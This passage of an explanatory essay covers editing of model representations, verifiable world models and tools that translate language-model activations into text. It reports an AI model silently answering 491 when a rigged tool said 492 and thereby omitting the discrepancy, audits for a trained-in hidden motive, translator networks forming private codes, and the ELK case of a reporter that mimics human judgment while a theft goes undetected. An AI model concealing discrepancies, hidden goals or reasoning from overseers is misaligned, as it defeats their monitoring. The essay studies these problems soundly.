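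In a further experiment, training documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, and models that later learned to hack adopted those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can add a new association but does not easily override an existing one. They tested one model and a claim about what is acceptable, so the result may not apply equally to a claim about baking. The result is still a reason not to treat correct answers as proof that an edit has replaced the old information.

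### Features on a circle

The shape of a representation also limits which edits work. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Their experiments indicated that two of the models use the circle to answer questions such as what day is two days after Monday.

Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and Monday is at (1, 0). Each day is then 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees further round, which puts Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The difference between Monday and Tuesday is

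(0.62, 0.78) − (1, 0) = (−0.38, 0.78)

Adding this vector to Monday gives Tuesday, but adding it to Thursday gives about (−1.28, 1.22) instead of Friday. This point is 1.76 from the centre, well outside the circle, and its direction is between those of Wednesday and Thursday. Rotating by 51.4 degrees moves every day to the next one. The representation therefore supports "one day later" as a rotation but not as a fixed addition.

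The strength of the edit also matters. Moving halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday gives (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the centre and not close to any day. Moving halfway along the arc gives a point on the circle between Tuesday and Wednesday.

A short straight step stays close to the circle. Moving a distance s along the tangent takes a point √(1 + s²) − 1 away from the circle, which is 0.005 for a step of 0.1 but 0.41, about 83 times as far, for a step of 1. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found the same pattern on artificial curved surfaces. Stronger straight-line edits moved points further off the surface, and edits that followed the curve had a greater advantage when the surface was more sharply curved.

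*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also favours following the curve, using questions about days and months. But the choice makes no difference for some edits. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) describes a procedure that draws a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moves a prompt's activation along it. An edit from one day exactly to another adds the difference between their averages, as a straight-line edit would. The methods differ only at points between days, or when someone reuses one difference for another pair.

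### Two networks that draw the same skull

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared networks with the same output but different internal formats in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it for every position draws a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites among random variations. The researchers used ordinary training to make a second network with the same layout draw the same skull.

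In the bred network, changing one weight could open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes while the rest still looked like a skull. Changing single weights in the trained network mostly caused distortions that did not correspond to parts of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's format fractured, because the network computes one feature in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others.

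Both networks draw the skull equally well, so the picture doesn't reveal this difference. Because the networks share a layout, some setting of the trained network's weights must draw the skull with its mouth open, but reaching that setting may require changing nearly every weight. The comparison covers only a few pictures and very small networks, so it shows that such differences can occur, but not how common they are in language models.

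### Letting the edited state run

After an edit, a world model's later predictions also have to reflect the change. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether a single edit to a latent state is enough to make a rollout follow the intended future. Their network used a latent state of 192 numbers to predict the motion of two discs that could collide in a box. Its training data included sudden changes in one disc's velocity.

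They first showed the network the changed velocity through its normal input. It predicted the new paths correctly, so it was able to represent the change and work out what followed. They then built the edit in four steps:

1. For 1,024 training cases, they subtracted the latent state without the velocity change from the state with it.
2. They found the few directions that accounted for most of these differences.
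3. They fitted a simple formula that takes the discs' current positions and velocities and the requested change, and gives the distance to move along each direction.
4. In new cases, they added the resulting vector to the latent state once and let the network predict 12 more steps on its own.

One or two directions were not enough, but with four the procedure met the required standard in two of three newly trained networks. The third fell short in cases without a collision, where 71.1% of its rollouts passed instead of the required 80%. Random changes of the same size failed in all three networks. The formula also worked when the researchers changed a disc's horizontal and vertical velocity together, although they had fitted it only to changes in one or the other.

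The four directions are not a separate store for velocity. By the researchers' measure, less than 3% of the edit's effect remained in them after one step, and the rest had spread to the other numbers. The edit worked because the dynamics model could use the change and carry it forward. This did not happen with the edit that moved Pichai to Apple and left Google unchanged.

Edits to a disc's position gave no such evidence. The rollouts passed the basic test after the intended edit, but also after a random edit and after no edit. The test was evidently too lenient for the small shifts in position that Liu and Chen used.

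The networks in the main experiment had trained on velocity changes like those in the test, and they received the discs' positions and velocities as numbers. The study therefore does not show whether a short list of directions would do the same in a model that learned from ordinary video.

### Poor tools or a limiting format?

An edit may fail only because researchers used the wrong tool. In Othello-GPT, they could cleanly change the model's internal board by adding a vector once they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. On GPT-J, switching from ROME to Huang and colleagues' method raised accuracy on logical consequences from 52.6% to 67.3%.

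The evidence for a limiting format is stronger for facts stored in weights. The most successful editing methods supply many of a new fact's consequences, by listing related facts, training on examples of what follows, or describing a whole imagined world in documents. LLaMA could often work out the consequences of a fact when its prompt introduced the fact with "Imagine that." But its weights may still hold many of the old conclusions as separate answers, which would make the weights extrinsic for this kind of change. If so, a better editor could find and replace more of those answers, but only one by one.

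Liu and Chen's work suggests a way to separate the explanations for a failed edit. Researchers should first check that the model knows the background facts, then present the change through its normal input. If the model can't work out the consequences of the change, the problem is probably in the model, although Andreas's example shows that an edit can sometimes work where a prompt fails. If the model can work them out, researchers can copy the complete internal state from that run into another. If the copy works but a smaller edit doesn't, a suitable state exists, and researchers then need to find how small a successful edit can be.

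A fair test of format would run the same search for small edits, with the same amount of computation, on two networks that have the same information and give the same answers. If the search consistently found small, clean edits in one network and only large ones in the other, the search method could not explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues came close to this test, but they varied one weight at a time instead of searching for the best combination of weights.

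Researchers could study edits to stored facts by training two small language models from the same starting point, on texts that differ only in who runs Google and what follows from that. The second model's answers would be the target for a complete edit of the first. If a small change to the first model's weights reproduced those answers, earlier editing failures would seem to be due to the tools. If even a thorough search found only changes spread across most of the weights, the format would be the better explanation.

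## What people can read and check in each format

Suppose a robot plans to shove a bucket across the kitchen floor towards a glass vase, and its world model predicts that the bucket will stop before it hits the vase. Someone who has to approve the plan wants to know what the model predicts and what the prediction depends on. The model's format affects how much of this they can learn by inspecting the model.

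If the model is a program, the inspector can find the line that computes the stopping distance, run it for other speeds and floors, and replay earlier shoves to check its predictions. The inspector needs to run the program as well as read it, because the names in it can mislead. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. A reader might expect randomNum(10, 2) to return at most 10, but it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Running it a few hundred times would make the mistake obvious.

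Anyone can watch a generated video of the bucket stopping short of the vase, but the video doesn't show whether the network accounted for friction or imitated training videos in which buckets usually stop. The inspector can generate more videos with a heavier bucket or a wetter floor, though current models often respond weakly to such changes. A floor plan shows that the vase is 60 centimetres from the bucket, which the inspector can check with a tape measure, but it contains no rule for how far a bucket slides.

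People can't read a latent state directly. The numbers in RoboJEPA's state, for example, have no labels. To inspect the state, people need a translator, such as a probe for one chosen fact or a network that describes the state in words. If the translator's output is "the vase is safe" and the vase breaks, the error may be in the world model or in the translator, so people need to measure the translator's errors separately.

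### Proving that a plan is safe

Some researchers want to base the safety of AI systems on models that people and programs can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of such approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks whether the AI satisfies the specification in the world model and provides a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

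In the kitchen, the specification could be that the bucket never touches the vase. A bucket that starts at speed v slides a distance

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ measures the friction between bucket and floor, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Nobody knows μ exactly, so the world model can include every value from 0.1 to 0.5. At 1 metre per second, the bucket slides 10 centimetres on the roughest of these floors and 51 on the smoothest. The verifier can therefore prove that a vase 60 centimetres away is safe on all of them.

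If someone waxes the floor and μ falls to 0.05, the bucket slides 102 centimetres and hits the vase. The proof contains no error, but it covers only floors with a μ of at least 0.1. In general,

P(accident) ≤ P(accident if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

If there is a 1% chance that the floor is outside the range, the proof can't guarantee that the risk is below 1%, however rigorous it is.

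One objection is that nobody can write an adequate model for the AI systems that cause the most concern. An AI that runs a company or designs medicines might have to meet the specification that nobody is harmed. Whether a plan meets it depends on human bodies, markets and how people react, and nobody has reliable equations for these. The people who write the model also can't include effects they haven't thought of. Fodor considered this question of what is relevant to be the deeper frame problem.

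*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the world model need not be "complete", because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the AI will operate. The proof about the vase doesn't need to include the vase's colour or what the family will have for dinner. This reply works well for narrow specifications in controlled surroundings. It is much weaker for a general-purpose system, because the paper also says the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and almost everything is relevant to a broad specification.

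Another reply is that people don't have to write the model themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent refine a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic abstraction of it for a verifier to check. It cites earlier research in which the error of such an abstraction was measurable. Suppose the abstraction understates the chance of an accident by at most 0.1 percentage points at each step. Over a plan of 100 steps, the chance of an accident could then be up to 10 percentage points higher than the verifier's result. An engineer could allow for that margin, but only if the limit also holds in situations the agent has never encountered. MuZero's errors on unfamiliar actions are a reason to doubt that it would.

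Schema's success on ARC-AGI-3 shows that language models can write accurate, checkable models of unfamiliar games, which weakens the objection for small worlds. Doing the same for larger worlds remains a research goal. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a programme under Dalrymple in 2024 to develop the approach. In February 2026, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* still presented learned, verifiable world models as a "vision" with emerging evidence.

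*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes using a world model without an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but would not pursue goals in the world. It could help researchers build more capable AI safely, or it could check other systems' plans. For example, it could estimate the probability that the robot's shove will break the vase, and a simple rule could block the plan if the estimate is too high.

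Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the system from becoming an agent. Its training objective would not depend on interactions with the real world, and people might ask it only counterfactual questions. For instance, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which can cause the bank to fail. Asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast avoids rewarding the system for that kind of influence. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

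A Scientist AI can consider many theories at once, so nobody has to settle on one model in advance. But its users have to be sure that an answer about the vase reflects what its theories imply about the vase, which is hard if the theories don't use human concepts.

### When concepts do not match

Some mismatches are harmless because a translator can recover the missing variables exactly. For example, a network that stores the sum and difference of the ball's and the bucket's positions has no separate variable for either object, but a translator can calculate both positions. However, if a network like MuZero uses the same vector for a blue corridor and a green one, no translator can recover the colour, because the vector doesn't contain it.

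A network may also represent the world in terms that give no definite answer to a human question. For example, it might describe floors by their grip, temperature and chemical composition. In ordinary kitchens, some combination of these may closely match what people call a clean floor. But if the floor is covered in disinfectant foam, the combination may have a value that means neither "clean" nor "dirty", and people might also disagree about which word is right.

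Even when a question has a definite answer and the network's state contains it, people may be unable to tell whether a translator is reporting that answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner that looks for actions with good predicted recordings. In the main example, the system guards a diamond in a vault. A plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, but to predict it, the network may have had to represent the theft and the picture.

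Engineers could train a second network, which the report calls a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer whether the diamond is still there. They can only train it on cases in which people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

| What the reporter does | Diamond in place | Theft that people can detect | Theft that people cannot detect |
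|---|---|---|---|
| Translates what the predictor represents | "Yes" | "No" | "No" |
| Predicts what a person would conclude | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" |

Training covers only the two middle columns, so both reporters score perfectly. Collecting more examples or hiring better experts to label them moves some thefts from the last column into the training data, but the reporters still differ on thefts that remain undetectable.

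Christiano and colleagues considered favouring reporters that are simpler or need less computation, since imitating a person's reasoning should be a lot of work. This helps honest translation if the predictor has something close to a concept of a diamond being in a room. If its concepts are very different, translation could be harder than imitation, and this approach would then favour the reporter that imitates people.

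The argument shows that training on human answers does not guarantee a faithful translator, but not that such training usually produces an unfaithful one. Probes read Othello-GPT's board accurately, for example, although the researchers could check them against the true board in every game. If a theft were undetectable, researchers would have no true answer to check the translator against, so they couldn't find out that they had chosen the wrong one.

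### Turning activations into text

One recent method trains a translator without any human answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of a language model. The first receives an activation vector h from the original model and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Both start by learning from summaries of the text that the original model was reading, and then train together to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. The score is

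1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The translators in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can contain information that the model's own output leaves out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool for a problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a different method of tracing the calculation found the same. References to deception appeared only when the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive anyone.

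Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the translator and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to edit activations. While Claude was writing a couplet, the text description of its activations included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", reconstructed vectors from the old and new versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The successes are evidence that the description captured something the model used.

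### How far to trust the descriptions

The translations also contain many false claims, and the rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly constant during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, a translation might name a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring words. People can check claims about the input text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was planning this way.

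Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of a description. A passport number identifies a person but doesn't describe them. Likewise, a sentence may contain enough information for the second network to reconstruct the right activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. Dingeto used a publicly released translator for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in the translator's descriptions with a false alternative and reconstructed the activation again. The change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of the claims. Paraphrasing a description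 hardly affected the score, but hiding its content words lowered it severely, so the score depends mainly on the general subject.

The 2% is a lower bound. In a related check, Dingeto's method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the main test misses real dependence just as often, the second network would use only about 7.5% of the claims. The test measures whether the second network uses a claim, not whether the claim is true. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat a high reconstruction score as support for any particular detail.

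The two networks could develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the second network can decode. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in their translators for Claude, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. The training method can therefore produce private codes, but there is little evidence that they affect the translators people use now.

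One way to reduce errors in the descriptions is to have another AI reward true claims and penalise false ones during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this in a short final stage, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used the penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague, because a vague claim is harder to get wrong.

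Dingeto changed the model being read instead of the translator. A small language model was trained together with extra linear functions that predicted chosen facts from its activations, such as whether certain words occur in the text. This pushed the model to keep those facts in a readable form. In a later test, an adversary rewrote descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high. A new probe still ranked the true claim above the false one in 95% of pairs, compared with 51% for a model without the extra training. The method protects only facts chosen beforehand, so it would not help with a concept that nobody expected the model to have.

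### Descriptions and causes

An accurate description of an internal state can still leave out what would change the system's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on thousands of unexpected things that language models did in ordinary conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing randomNum and gave the wrong range for randomNum(10, 2) in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

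They then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including a translator of the kind described above. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. An overnight search for better ways to use the tools didn't change it.

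The translations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were mostly visible in the conversation already. The translations included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims in which the change altered the behaviour, so the predictor had to guess at causes by looking at which ideas appeared together.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. Sometimes the model chose the marked answer but answered correctly when the mark was removed, and sometimes it gave the same wrong answer with or without the mark. A judge tried to distinguish these cases using a translation of the activation at the last mark. The judge's score rose early in the translator's training but did not rise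 again with further training or better translators. One possible reason is that the activations contain little information about what the model would have answered without the mark.

The translators did better at describing what the model had inferred about a text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate when a book was written, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given translations of its own activations than when given the text. So the translations can recover information missing from the model's answers, but they add little about the causes of its behaviour.

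Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours in their test were fairly simple, and that safety investigators often want to know what a model believed rather than what would have changed its answer. But such a belief usually matters because of what the model would have done without it. If a translation suggests that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction, this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped without permission. The researchers recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

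AI companies have nevertheless moved towards tools of this kind. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable components. That has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations when it audits models before release, though it tries to confirm the results with other methods before fully trusting them.

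Investigators can often learn what a model is doing from the reasoning it writes out. Lindsey considers the problem urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. If this trend continues, people will depend more on reading activations, which is prone to error.

Some researchers still try to explain the mechanisms directly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers have misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In an older image-recognition network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis and expects it to apply to very large language models too. If it does, an inspector could read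 a network's parts without a translator but would still have to work out what they do together, which can be hard when the parts are as numerous and local as Othello-GPT's rules.
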